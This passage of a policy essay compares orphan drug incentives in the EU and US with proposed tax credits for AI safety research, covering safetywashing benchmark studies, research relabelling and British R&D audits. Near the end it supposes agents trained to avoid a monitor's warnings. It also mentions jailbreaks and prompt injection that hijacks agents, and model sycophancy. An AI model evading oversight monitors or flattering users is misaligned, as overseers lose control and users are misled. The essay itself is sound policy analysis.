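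The EU's new pharmaceutical law abolishes this review. National governments adopted the law in September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU medicine rules promise access boost but raise industry tensions* (2026). The European Parliament gave its final approval on November 25. The law enters into force on December 23, and most of it applies from December 2028, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026) from EPTRI, a network for research on children's medicines.

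The table shows the main orphan provisions of the compromise text on which the law is based. It draws on Sidley and on *How the EU Pharma Package will reshape orphan drug regulation* by CMS (the law firm, not the US Medicare agency).

| | Law since 2000 | Reform |
|---|---|---|
| Standard exclusivity | 10 years | 9 years |
| "Breakthrough" drug, which reduces illness or deaths from a disease with no authorized medicine | 10 years | 11 years |
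| Drug authorized on the basis of published literature | 10 years | 4 years |
| Further rare diseases | A separate 10 years for each | One extra year, at most twice |
| Bonus for studies in children | 2 years | None |
| Review that can shorten exclusivity | After five years | None |
| Designation because sales would not cover costs | Possible | Not possible |

The reform keeps both tests but shifts decisions on designation from the European Commission to the EMA. It also lets the EMA assess rival applications during the last two years of exclusivity. Sidley estimates that the old ten-year exclusivity lasted about 11 years in practice, because the EMA could begin assessing rivals only after the ten years ended.

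The biggest change for serial designation is that all of a company's orphan approvals for one active substance will share a single period of exclusivity. Suppose a drug is approved in Europe for one rare disease in 2030, a second in 2034 and a third in 2036. Under the old rule, protection would end in 2040, 2044 and 2046. Under the new rule, it would end for all three in 2041, after nine years plus two one-year extensions, so the third use would be protected for five years instead of ten.

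But each extra year also covers the first disease, where sales may be much larger. If the drug makes €400 million a year in profit from the first disease and €20 million from the third, one more year of protection for the first covers €400 million, twice what ten years of protection for the third would cover. The reform limits how long a company can protect a drug by adding diseases, but an extension is worth most to companies whose drugs already sell well. How much a company gains depends on its patents and on how far prices fall when competitors arrive.

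Companies can still use the old rule for a while. The law firm Hogan Lovells suggests that companies close to a further orphan approval consider speeding up their applications to get the full ten years.

Ding and colleagues doubt that changes to exclusivity will bring many more orphan drugs to European patients, because companies' decisions depend heavily on what national health systems will pay.

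### American proposals since 1980

Proposals to limit American orphan rewards are older than the Orphan Drug Act. KEI's *Excerpts from “Comments on the Orphan Drug Act and Government Sponsored Monopolies”* reproduces a statement from the record of a 1992 Senate hearing that describes a bill Representative Elizabeth Holtzman introduced in 1980 to help pay for drugs with little commercial value. Companies would have had to estimate their costs and revenue over ten years, and the government could have required them to agree to repay its money if a drug became particularly profitable. The bill did not pass.

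In 1990, Congress passed a bill that would have let the FDA consider how fast the number of patients was growing, largely to remove AIDS drugs from the program. It would also have given marketing rights to companies that developed the same drug simultaneously. President George H. W. Bush vetoed it.

The Senate's antitrust subcommittee took up the issue in January 1992 at a hearing subtitled "Invitation to High Prices". A statement for the hearing used human growth hormone as one of its main examples. Genentech's version, Protropin, had US sales of $157 million in 1990, from a market of perhaps 15,000 patients at most. Eli Lilly, a rival, had told the FDA in 1987 that if Protropin was an orphan, it had "found its Daddy Warbucks", the millionaire who takes in Little Orphan Annie. By 1992 Lilly was selling its own orphan growth hormone, and both companies charged as much as $30,000 per patient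 a year. The statement urged Congress to restore the profit test and require detailed financial disclosure.

#### Adding up patients across diseases

A combined count would deny rewards to a drug once its uses together reached 200,000 patients. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that the Johns Hopkins critics of the Orphan Drug Act favored withholding incentives from products with more than that many patients or with strong economic potential. A study led by William Padula suggests a simpler approach, limiting either the number of orphan approvals per drug or the total years of benefit, according to Citeline's *The Cost Of ‘Stacking’ Orphan Indications And A Case For Reform*.

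The effect of a limit on orphan rewards depends on which patients Congress counts. If it counted only patients with rare diseases, about a quarter of the drugs that Socal and colleagues examined would lose some exclusivity. If it also counted patients with common diseases, drugs like Humira would lose all orphan rewards. Neither version would have denied orphan rewards for Gleevec's first two approvals, which together covered far fewer than 200,000 patients.

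The main objection to limiting orphan rewards is that a trial in a rare disease costs just as much when the drug also treats other diseases. The FDA Law Blog argued in 2017 that the Orphan Drug Act is "working exactly as intended" when a company earns separate rewards for separate diseases.

A combined count would do the most harm if it took away rewards a company already had. A drug with 195,000 patients across three diseases could lose its existing protection by adding a fourth disease with 8,000, so its maker would probably not develop it for the fourth. Medicare's 2022 rule on second orphan designations created the same problem. Congress could avoid this problem by denying rewards only for the new use.

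#### Capping sales or reclaiming the money

A sales cap would end exclusivity once a drug had earned a set amount. The cap would use actual sales, so the FDA would not have to predict them. The repeal bill that three senators introduced in 2025 would apply a similar limit to the exemption from Medicare negotiation.

Companies would object that they need a few large successes to pay for many failures. Suppose a company would spend $100 million of its own money on a drug with a one-in-five chance of success. If success would bring in $550 million, the expected return would be $110 million and the project would be worthwhile. If a cap reduced the revenue from success to $450 million, the expected return would fall to $90 million and the company should abandon the project.

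Reclaiming the tax credit from successful drugs, as the Holtzman bill would have allowed for its subsidies, would deter fewer trials. On a $100 million trial, the credit is $25 million. A company with a one-in-five chance of success expects to repay at most $5 million, so it keeps at least $20 million. If the trial tests a new use of an established drug and has a 70% chance of success, the company expects to repay up to $17.5 million. Repayment therefore takes the most from the least risky trials. But the government would recover little, at most a fifth of its money on average in the first case, and the drug's price would not change.

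#### Ending the credit for drugs already on sale

Congress could limit the orphan drug tax credit to drugs that the FDA has not yet approved for any use. About one in six orphan designations granted in 2025 went to approved drugs, so the rule would affect many trials. The government would save money on the trials that companies would run even without the credit.

It would also stop some useful trials, like the $40 million trial in the earlier example, which would lose $5 million without the credit. Companies could also get around the rule by starting rare-disease trials before a drug's first approval, perhaps before they knew enough about the drug to design the trials well.

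A lower credit would be a compromise. At half the current rate, the credit on that $40 million trial would be $5 million, just enough for the company to break even. A lower credit would also fit Chua and Gottlieb's view that established drugs may need less help than new ones. Some members of Congress have wanted to increase the rewards instead. A bill reintroduced in 2017 would have given companies six more months of exclusivity for winning approval of an existing drug for a rare disease, according to the FDA Law Blog.

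#### Bringing back the profit test

Herder would remove the limit on patient numbers and have the FDA judge instead whether the market neglects a group of patients, for whatever reason. The rewards could then support research on diseases of the poor, on drugs for pregnant women, and on which of several existing treatments works best. A very profitable drug for a rare disease would no longer qualify.

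This is the only proposal that would directly check, before a company starts its trials, whether it needs the subsidy. But it relies on companies' own forecasts, and the FDA took 25 years to act on the unreasonable forecast behind buprenorphine's designation. A slow or unpredictable review would also make it harder for small firms to raise money.

Requiring companies to repay the credit if sales exceeded their forecasts could discourage them from understating those forecasts. The Holtzman bill provided for both a ten-year forecast and a possible duty to repay.

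### How accurate a stricter test must be

Any stricter test will exclude some companies that would have run their trials anyway and some that needed the help. Suppose 100 trials cost $40 million each and the government gives a 25% credit, or $10 million per trial. Thirty of the trials would have gone ahead without it. If a new test correctly excludes 20 of those 30 but wrongly excludes five of the other 70, those five trials never happen.

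The government saves $250 million, more than the $200 million it would spend to run the five lost trials itself, so the test is worthwhile by that standard. If ten trials of each kind failed the test instead, the government would save $200 million but lose trials that would cost $400 million to run.

With a 25% credit, a stricter eligibility test is worthwhile only if it blocks more than three unnecessary subsidies for every real trial it stops. At the original 50%, it had to block more than one, because each refusal saved twice as much. Congress therefore weakened the case for a stricter test when it halved the credit. The calculation leaves out exclusivity and the Medicare exemption, which can cost far more than the credit.

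Yin estimated that up to 10% of the trials attributed to the Act in its early years were relabelled. If those were the only waste, a test that caught all of them would fail this standard if it wrongly refused more than about 4% of the other trials. But the estimate leaves out trials in long-recognized rare diseases that companies would have run without the Act. These may well account for more of the wasted money, and neither a stricter subset rule nor a combined patient count would reliably identify them. Identifying them in advance would require the kind of financial forecasts that the FDA struggled to assess in 1983.

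## How general AI work could be classed as safety research

AI safety research aims to prevent AI systems from doing harm, such as helping someone build a weapon or acting against their users' wishes. Unlike a drug for a rare disease, safety research could benefit almost everyone, but companies may underfund it because the company that pays for it captures only part of the benefit. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel estimate in *Racing to Safety* that spending on making AI systems more powerful is tens to hundreds of times the spending on making them safe.

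*Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) calls the Orphan Drug Act a "blueprint" for a proposed tax credit for AI safety research. Arbel points out that drug companies already had plenty of money, and the orphan credit changed what they spent it on. A safety credit could do the same for AI companies.

A subsidy for AI safety research could also share the Act's weaknesses. Much AI work is dual-use, meaning that it makes a system safer and also more capable or easier to sell. A company could claim the subsidy for such work even if it had planned to do it anyway.

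### What the proposals count as safety

As of early December 2026, the United States had no federal tax credit specifically for AI safety research. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, gives the clearest list of what one might cover in its memo *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025). The group wants a 25% credit for developers that spend more on qualifying research than they did the year before, publish their findings, and maintain a publicly available policy for managing their models' risks. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would run the program, which would expire after ten years.

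Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025) reports that the group began pressing Republicans in March 2025 to include the credit in that year's budget package. The package became the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which widened the Medicare exclusion for orphan drugs but did not create an AI safety credit.

The memo lists eight areas of qualifying research and defines each in one line. For example, it defines "AI Safety" as "investigation of robustness and fail-safe mechanisms". The last column of the table gives invented examples of product work that a company might fit under each area.

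| Area | Qualifying research | Product work that might fit |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Robustness and fail-safe mechanisms | Reducing errors on unusual requests |
| Alignment | Making systems follow human values | Training a chatbot to give answers that users like |
| Security | Protection from attacks and unauthorized access | Guarding customer accounts and trade secrets |
| Transparency | Interpreting and explaining what models do | Finding out why a model fails at a customer's task |
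| Governance | Oversight and risk management | Building compliance tools for business customers |
| Bias and fairness | Finding and reducing discrimination | Improving speech recognition for more accents |
| Data privacy | Methods that protect personal data | Adding features that hospitals require |
| Human-AI collaboration | Effective ways for people to work with AI | Designing a better coding assistant |

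The definitions are also easy to stretch. In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, the same group's longer explanation of the plan, Haykel describes fairness research as work to ensure that "all users enjoy comparable benefits". That could include making a chatbot as good in Portuguese as in English, which would bring in more customers.

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel have a similar range of work in mind. Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed a draft of their article, lists research on alignment and interpretability, testing against attacks, and training staff in secure design. In that draft, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel recommended starting with broad categories that officials could verify and refining them later, because waiting for perfect measures would favor work on capability. According to a summary of Arbel (2025) in *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, the IRS could use industry benchmarks (standard tests of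 AI models) to tell genuine safety research from false claims.

Other bills in Congress would spend money on AI without creating such a credit. H.R. 6402 would fund grants to study and build safer AI models, according to congress.wiki's *Ensuring Safe and Ethical AI Development Through Safe AI Research Grants*. A grant for building a safer model could pay for much of the model itself. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill to write the government's AI standards office into law and authorize its funding. PolicyRisk's *AI Workforce Training Act* describes a 30% credit for employers who teach their staff to use AI.

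Regulation could make a safety credit more wasteful. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would each create a federal regulator and a system for evaluating advanced models. If one passed, developers might have to pay for evaluations anyway, and a credit for them would then subsidize work the law already required.

### Splitting and serial designation in AI research

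An AI developer could present part of a general project as safety research, much as a drugmaker can present a rare subset of a common disease as a separate condition. Suppose the developer spends six months training a new model and tests it every week. The tests show whether the training is working and whether the new model beats the old one, and a few check whether the new model could help someone make a weapon. The developer could describe the whole testing stage as safety evaluation and claim the credit for it.

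Under the FDA's 2013 rule, a company seeking orphan status for a drug for only some patients with a disease has to explain why the drug is unsuitable for the rest. An equivalent rule for AI would require the developer to show that the test results had no important use outside safety. Most of the weekly tests would not meet that requirement. The published proposals define what safety research includes, but they do not exclude work that also has other uses.

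Serial designation would be even easier to copy. For example, a monitoring system that reads everything an AI agent does and blocks suspicious actions counts as security research because it stops outsiders from hijacking the agent. It also counts as governance research because it keeps records for overseers, privacy research because it catches leaks of personal data, and safety research because it shuts the agent down when something goes wrong.

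A drugmaker usually has to run a new trial to win approval for another rare disease, so patients get at least some new evidence. The AI developer could use all four headings without doing any more research. For example, four teams might each claim 40% of the system's cost, for a total of 160%. The IRS would presumably refuse to pay twice for the same dollar of spending, but only if it noticed the duplication. Even an honest developer would benefit from the overlap, because it could argue for another heading if an examiner rejected one.

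### What four kinds of research do for safety and for sales

#### Preference training

In preference training, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind those people prefer. Developers use it to teach models to refuse dangerous requests and to do what users mean. It also helped turn systems that only continued text into chatbots that people pay for.

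Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, note that people prefer intelligent assistants, so training a model to satisfy their preferences can make it more capable. They also present the argument that much of this training is "business alignment", because the preferences concern tasks such as writing code and summarizing documents. Developers would do nearly all of it without a subsidy. The most likely exception is training for rare, dangerous situations that few customers encounter.

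#### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a model to learn why it behaves as it does. They might discover that a model is concealing something, which tests of its behavior could miss. Engineers can use the same methods to trace errors or find parts of a model that waste computing power.

The commercial return is probably less certain here than in the other three fields, so a subsidy is more likely to change what a developer does. This is hard to check, because Ren and colleagues left the field out of their study for lack of well-established benchmarks.

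#### Evaluations

Developers, and sometimes governments, use evaluations to learn what a model can do. Testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon is useful for deciding whether to release the model, but has little use in advertising.

Other tests serve both purposes. GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, was intended for research on how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. It has since become a common measure of general ability, and *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses it this way. A developer that claimed a safety credit for running GPQA would receive a subsidy for producing a score it already wanted for its product launch.

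#### Security

Security research includes defenses against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. It also includes preventing instructions hidden in web pages or emails from hijacking an AI agent, and protecting the model from theft. All of this can prevent serious misuse.

Security work also has commercial value. A bank will not let an agent handle its email if a stranger can take control of the agent by sending it a message, and a developer whose model is stolen may lose its lead over competitors. Developers might therefore have paid for security work anyway, even if it does not make their models more intelligent.

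### How closely safety scores track capability

If the IRS relied on benchmarks to check claims, it would need benchmarks that measure safety separately from general capability. Ren and colleagues tested whether existing benchmarks do this. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability improvements as safety progress.

They started with the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading comprehension. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the single weighted combination of scores that best captured the differences between models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means the order is identical,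 and a negative one means more capable models tend to do worse on the safety benchmark.

| Benchmark | What a higher score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Used to study supervision of advanced AI | 77.7% |
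| Discrim-Eval | Less discrimination in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just agreeing with the user | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology section | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the first four benchmarks in the table track capability at least as well as ordinary capability tests do. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied are strongly correlated with capability, which means a developer could raise its scores on them just by training a bigger model.

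The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of subject. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when its stated confidence is 70%. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy because it also improves when a model gets more answers right. A measure that isolates calibration had a correlation of only 20.1%.

Ren and colleagues also give the example of Google DeepMind, which reported scores from the wrong section of BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, as a safety result. In that section, the passage states the answer. The section is there only for comparison with the ambiguous questions that test for bias, and scores on it had a 76.8% correlation with capability.

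The paper names three causes of safetywashing: companies want good publicity, people tend to accept anything a safety team publishes as safety research, and researchers describe their work as safety to win grants. A tax credit would strengthen the financial motive and extend it to companies with much larger budgets. Ren and colleagues did not measure how often any of this happens.

The correlations also compare finished models from different developers, so they are little help in judging any one research project. Larger models give answers that people like better, but a team could still use preference training to make a particular model safer without making it more capable. When the correlation is high, a better score is weak evidence of safety research, but the research could still be genuine.

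#### What later studies found

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for most of their analysis. Model rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capability rankings than with rankings on other tests of the same concept. The correlation with capability was strongly negative for privacy and unsafe behavior. The results were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

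Tests of refusal were an exception. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, a trade-off that general ability does not explain. By contrast, accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models.

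Wang and colleagues studied tests for AI agents, using up to 22 models. In one, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The headline score correlated at 0.76 with a test of general knowledge, but the share of safe records labelled correctly correlated at only 0.16. A program that always answered "unsafe" would get a headline score of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

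The safest models also differed between agent tests. Of the 18 models that completed three of the tests, Llama-3.1-8B was the best at not carrying out harmful tasks and the worst at recognizing safe records. This is not surprising, since the tests measure different things, but a developer could pick the test on which its model did well.

These samples are small. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 when they had tested only nine models, but it fell to 0.16 after they tested more. The exact percentages in the older study of 26 models deserve some caution for the same reason, although the larger study by Desai and colleagues supports the general finding.

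Even with a perfect benchmark, the IRS could not tell whether a developer needed the money. Resistance to jailbreaks, for example, does not simply improve with capability, but customers may demand it. An outsider can check that a benchmark has a low correlation with capability, just as they can check that a disease has fewer than 200,000 patients, but neither fact shows whether the company would have done the work anyway.

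### Relabelled research in China

The best estimate of how much spending companies relabel as research comes from manufacturing. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studied a program that cuts a firm's income tax rate to 15% if it spends enough of its revenue on research. From 2008, when the normal rate became 25%, the minimum was 6% of sales for small firms, 4% for medium-sized ones and 3% for large ones.

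Suppose a large firm has sales of 1 billion yuan, taxable profit of 100 million and research spending of 25 million, or 2.5% of sales. If it reports another 5 million of research, it reaches 3% and saves 10 million in tax. Spending 5 million on real research would be worthwhile, but relabeling 5 million of office expenses as research would save the same tax and cost almost nothing.

Chen and colleagues examined tax records covering about 300,000 firms a year. Unusually many firms reported research spending right at the minimum for their size, and they did not cluster at the minimums for other sizes. Large foreign-owned firms started to cluster at their own minimum only after 2008, when they lost their low tax rates.

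The firms' other costs revealed the relabelling. Chinese accounting rules put research under administrative expenses, along with items such as business travel and office equipment. Among large firms, these other administrative expenses dropped at the threshold by 0.8% of sales, about a quarter of the research they had to report. The drop was larger for small and medium-sized firms.

Chen and colleagues model how firms choose between doing research and relabelling other spending as research. They estimate that 24.2% of reported research spending was relabelled and the rest was real, and they find that the program did increase research. They acknowledge that some firms may have shifted money from administration to research, or started counting research they had previously overlooked. Either would make the true share of relabelling lower.

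The 24.2% figure is not a forecast for AI, because American tax enforcement and the size of the reward would both differ. But relabelling would be harder to catch in AI. A Chinese tax inspector could in principle see that a hotel bill was not research. An AI developer would be relabelling real experiments done by researchers, so an inspector would have to judge what the experiments were for.

The credit that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes also has a threshold, because a developer must spend more than it did the year before. Haykel illustrates the plan with an invented company, Matrix, that spends $40 million on qualifying research and receives 25% of the whole amount, or $10 million. (Haykel describes this as income exempt from tax, which would save Matrix only $2.1 million at the 21% federal corporate rate. An ordinary credit would save it the full $10 million.)

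Suppose Matrix spent $39.5 million on safety research last year and is on course to spend $39 million this year, which would earn it no credit. If it reclassifies $1 million of general testing as safety research, it reports $40 million and receives $10 million. Haykel says the condition is meant to make the credit reward new research, but here Matrix has cut its research and collects the credit by relabelling a small amount of other work.

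The next year it has to report more than $40 million. A developer with a large budget for general work could meet that condition for many years by reclassifying a little more of that work as safety research each year, much as a drugmaker can add one orphan designation after another.

### An invented credit claim

Suppose a larger developer that meets the condition about the previous year spends $1 billion on a new model. It claims a 25% credit for the $250 million of this that it spent on the four kinds of dual-use research. The table shows how much of that work the developer would have done without the credit. The developer knows this amount, but the IRS doesn't.

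| Research | Amount claimed | Would have happened anyway | New because of the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training | $120 million | $120 million | None |
| Evaluations | $60 million | $56 million | $4 million |
| Security and monitoring | $50 million | $48 million | $2 million |
| Interpretability | $20 million | $12 million | $8 million |
| Total | $250 million | $236 million | $14 million |

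The credit costs the government $62.5 million and produces $14 million of new research, so each new dollar of research costs about $4.50. If only interpretability qualified, the government would pay $5 million for $8 million of new research. It would lose the other $6 million of new research but save $57.5 million.

The developer could make the larger claim without inventing any expenses, because every item is real research that plausibly fits one of the eight headings.

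A drugmaker that divides a common disease may lose sales by accepting a narrow label. The AI developer gains $30 million by calling preference training safety research and loses no sales, because the word "safety" appears on a tax return and does not limit what customers may do with the model. The developer keeps all of its outside profit, so *d* is 1 in the inequality for splitting and the right-hand side is zero. Relabelling is then profitable whenever the credit exceeds the cost of the paperwork and the expected penalty.

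The duty to publish could partly replace the missing check on relabelling. A developer may value the secrecy of its preference training methods at far more than $30 million and leave them out of the claim. It would have less reason to hide the results of routine evaluations, so it is more likely to relabel those. But the memo allows companies to redact findings for security reasons, which would weaken the duty where secrets are most valuable.

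Arbel thinks the risk of gaming is small. He argues that developers already have strong reasons to invest in capability, so it would be "economically irrational" for them to devise elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy, especially when exposure would damage their reputations. Arbel and Eyal-Cohen also propose audits.

This argument applies to a company that takes money for safety research and secretly spends it on something else. A developer can relabel its work without such a scheme, by carrying on with its existing plans and describing them as safety research. If its incentives to improve capability are as strong as Arbel says, it would certainly have done the dual-use work anyway, which makes the subsidy more wasteful.

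Reputation may still restrain the largest companies, for which $30 million is a small sum. But they do take an interest in research credits. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI’s Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* supports OpenAI's request to change when companies can claim the general research credit for computing power.

### The case for subsidizing dual-use research

A safety measure can make money and still protect people just as well. If a defense against hijacked agents prevents serious crimes, the public benefits even though the developer's customers wanted it too. Excluding all dual-use work would leave out much of the research most likely to end up in products.

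Greater capability also does not automatically make models safer, and work aimed at safety can achieve things that general progress would not. In Ren and colleagues' data, more capable models were more sycophantic and contained more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, reports that training aimed at safe behavior reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than general improvements in capability would predict.

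There may also be a lot of room for more safety research. OpenAI promised in 2023 to give a new safety team 20% of its computing power. Arbel says the team ended up with 1% to 2%, and the company disbanded it within a year. When a company spends that little on safety research, a credit has few existing projects to subsidize, so a larger share of the money could go to new ones.

A subsidy can also help by bringing research forward. Suppose a developer plans to build a $40 million defense in two years, when its customers will start to insist on it. Building it now would cost an extra $6 million, and having it early is worth $5 million to the company, so it waits. A 25% credit reduces the extra cost to $4.5 million, so the developer builds it now. The government pays $11.5 million for a defense that would have existed anyway, but the public gets it two years sooner. That could be well worth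 the money if attacks in those two years would otherwise cause hundreds of millions of dollars in damage.

The same reasoning does not support paying for work that the developer would have done at the same time and in the same way. That money is extra income, which the developer can spend on anything, including a more powerful model. Jensen (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, uses a theoretical model to examine general subsidies to competing developers. In the model, subsidizing a developer that cares much more about safety than its rivals often makes the outcome safer, but subsidizing one that cares only somewhat more can often make the outcome more dangerous.

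## Rules for policing a safety research subsidy

Britain and the United States both subsidize company research through the tax system, so their tax officials already decide which work counts as research. A credit for AI safety would be harder to administer, because officials would have to separate safety research from other research when the same experiment may serve both.

### How Britain cut errors in research claims

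Britain's tax relief for research cost £3 billion in 2014–15 and £7.5 billion in 2022–23. For most of that time, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, had no good estimate of how many claims were wrong. HMRC's *Approach to Research and Development tax reliefs 2023 to 2024* (2024) describes how the agency started inspecting a random sample of claims from small and medium-sized companies.

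In the sample for 2021–22, 49% of the claims were correct. In 30%, the company had done no qualifying research, and in 21% it had done some but claimed too much. HMRC saw signs of fraud in fewer than one case in ten. It gives the example of a small restaurant whose adviser persuades it to claim £4,000 for developing recipes and keeps £1,600 of it.

HMRC responded by requiring advance notice of claims for accounting periods from April 2023. Since August 2023, every claim has also needed a form with additional information that about half of claimants had not previously provided. Companies must name the officer responsible for the claim and any advisers who helped with it. HMRC increased the number of staff checking these claims from about 100 in 2020–21 to more than 500, and checked 17% of claims in 2023–24, up from 10% the year before.

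| Tax year | Error and fraud as a share of relief | Amount | Change in number of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | 16.7% | £1.13 billion | |
| 2021–22 | 17.6% | £1.34 billion | |
| 2022–23 | 9.9% | £759 million | −21% |
| 2023–24 | 6.4% | £493 million | −26% |
| 2024–25 | 5.3% (projected) | | −17% |

The 9.9% comes from Bloomberg Tax's *UK Sees Drop in R&D Credit Fraud, Rising Large Businesses Risks* (2025), and the later rates come from HMRC's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026). The National Audit Office reports that the remaining errors were large enough for the state auditor to qualify its opinion on HMRC's 2025–26 accounts.

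The new checks probably caused much of the fall in errors. Britain also made the relief less generous for small companies, which would discourage some bad claims, but that change applied only to spending from April 2023. The error rate had already dropped sharply for 2022–23, when about half of claimants had to file the new form. The later fall to 6.4% is harder to interpret because HMRC also changed how it estimates errors by large companies.

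Most of the claims that disappeared were small. HMRC's *Research and Development Tax Credits Statistics* (2025) shows that research spending in claims fell by only 1% in 2023–24, although the number of claims fell by 26%. The steepest falls since 2021–22 were in sectors such as hospitality and retail, where HMRC would not expect much research. The next year, spending rose by 7% while the number of claims fell again (Ingham, 2026, *R&D tax credit claims fall 17 per cent as SME claims drop*).

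These error rates count only claims that break the rules. A claim for genuine research counts as correct even if the company would have done the research without the relief. If a safety credit covered "robustness", an AI developer could claim for tests it already planned to run, and the error rate would not rise.

### What the checks cost honest companies

In 2023–24, the average check took 246 days, and 23% of checks ended without a correction. Complaints doubled to 423. HMRC upheld 207 of the 475 complaints it decided that year, though complaints often concern delays or poor service. When companies asked for a formal review of HMRC's decision on a claim, reviewers left 214 of 251 unchanged.

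The Chartered Institute of Taxation (CIOT) warned in July 2023 that HMRC was rejecting legitimate claims for R&D tax relief and wearing down other companies until they gave up (CIOT's *R&D tax relief crackdown deterring genuine claims, Institute warns* (2023)). According to Tax Journal, the institute later complained that caseworkers with little or no specialist knowledge were disregarding technical experts.

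HMRC accepts that its caseworkers are not experts in the technology. HMRC's *Research and Development (R&D) Communication Forum Minutes* (2026) state that caseworkers are "not held out to be competent professionals" and that their job is to test a company's evidence against the rules. One participant said that caseworkers were waiting three to four months for help from HMRC's software specialists. HMRC acknowledged that the specialists had limited capacity, but rejected a proposal to send complex cases to experts in the relevant field because it considered this a disproportionate use of resources.

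Nobody has measured how many honest claims Britain lost. First-time applicants to the scheme for small companies fell by 45% in 2022–23, and Tax Adviser's *R&D changes risk discouraging genuine innovation* reports a warning that cost and complexity may have deterred genuine claimants. But first-time claims had been the least reliable, with errors in 64% of their value. In Pressat's *Survey finds 78% of accountants say clients missed R&D tax relief* (2025), 78% of accountants said they had seen a client lose relief by missing the advance notice. The firm behind the survey advises companies on these claims, and the figure counts accountants rather than lost claims.

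In May 2026, HMRC started a pilot that lets small and medium-sized companies ask in advance whether a project counts as research. HMRC aims to answer within 40 days, according to Bloomberg Tax's *HMRC Launches Advance Assurance Service for R&D Tax Claims* (2026). An AI developer could use a similar service, but officials would have to judge its project before seeing the results.

A safety credit would have far fewer claimants than the British relief, so officials could check every large claim. They would need expertise in AI research more than a large staff. TaxWatch's *The SME R&D tax relief scheme* concludes that governments should design reliefs to prevent abuse from the start, which would be cheaper than fixing the rules after companies rely on them.

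### American tests and paperwork

The US general research credit has four tests, according to the IRS's *Instructions for Form 6765* (2025). A company must apply them separately to each product, process or piece of software:

- The costs must count as domestic research spending under tax law.
- The work must seek information that is technological in nature.
- The company must intend to use the results in a new or improved product or process.
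- Substantially all of the work must be part of a process of experimentation aimed at better function, performance, reliability or quality.

Much of an AI company's safety work and much of its capability work could pass these tests. The third test also favors commercially useful research, so a safety credit that excluded such research would have to reverse that test.

For tax years beginning after 2025, most large claimants must list the projects that make up at least 80% of their research spending, up to 50 projects, and break down the cost of each into wages, supplies, rented computers and contractors. The IRS delayed this requirement after large taxpayers and their advisers objected, according to a column in Accounting Today.

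Companies that later seek a larger credit through a refund have to identify the research activities behind each project (KPMG, 2025), but they don't have to do so on an original return. The IRS could therefore learn from the form that a developer spent $40 million on a project called "agent monitor", but it would have to ask what the monitor was for.

Another part of the US credit would be more useful against relabelling. The credit generally pays only for research spending above a base amount, and a company that starts counting a new category of spending must also count it in its base years.

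This would change the result for Matrix, the invented company that raised its reported safety research from $39.5 million to $40 million by reclassifying $1 million of general testing. Under the proposed safety credit, Matrix collects $10 million. If the credit paid 25% of only the increase over the previous year, it would collect $125,000. If Matrix had done $1 million of the same testing the year before, it would have to reclassify that too, raising the earlier total to $40.5 million, and would then collect nothing.

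In simulations, Chen and colleagues found that rewards for reaching a research threshold were more effective than ordinary tax credits when relabelling was common. But the Chinese threshold they studied was a share of sales, whereas Matrix only has to exceed its own total from the year before, which is much easier to do by relabelling.

Penalties would help less. Suppose relabelling earns a developer a credit of *S*. Officials detect it with probability *q*, take back the credit and charge a penalty of *f* times its value. The expected gain is

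*S*[1 − *q*(1 + *f*)]

If *q* is 17%, the share of claims that HMRC checked, the penalty has to be almost five times the credit to remove the gain. HMRC charges penalties only for careless or deliberate errors. If US officials did the same, a developer with a defensible reading of "robustness" would face no penalty, so it would gain from filing a claim unless officials were certain to reject it.

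### Five rules for one AI project

Suppose a developer spends $40 million on a monitor that blocks dangerous actions by its AI agents, and a 25% credit pays back $10 million. A year later, another team discovers that agents trained to avoid the monitor's warnings also complete more of their tasks, and the developer sells the improved agents.

The history of orphan drug incentives suggests five rules that might keep a safety research subsidy from paying for work developers would have done anyway.

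#### Exclude work that is useful outside safety

To decide whether a group of patients counts as an orphan subset, the FDA checks whether the drug is unsuitable for the remaining patients. An official applying a similar test to the monitor would have to find out whether it makes agents more capable or easier to sell.

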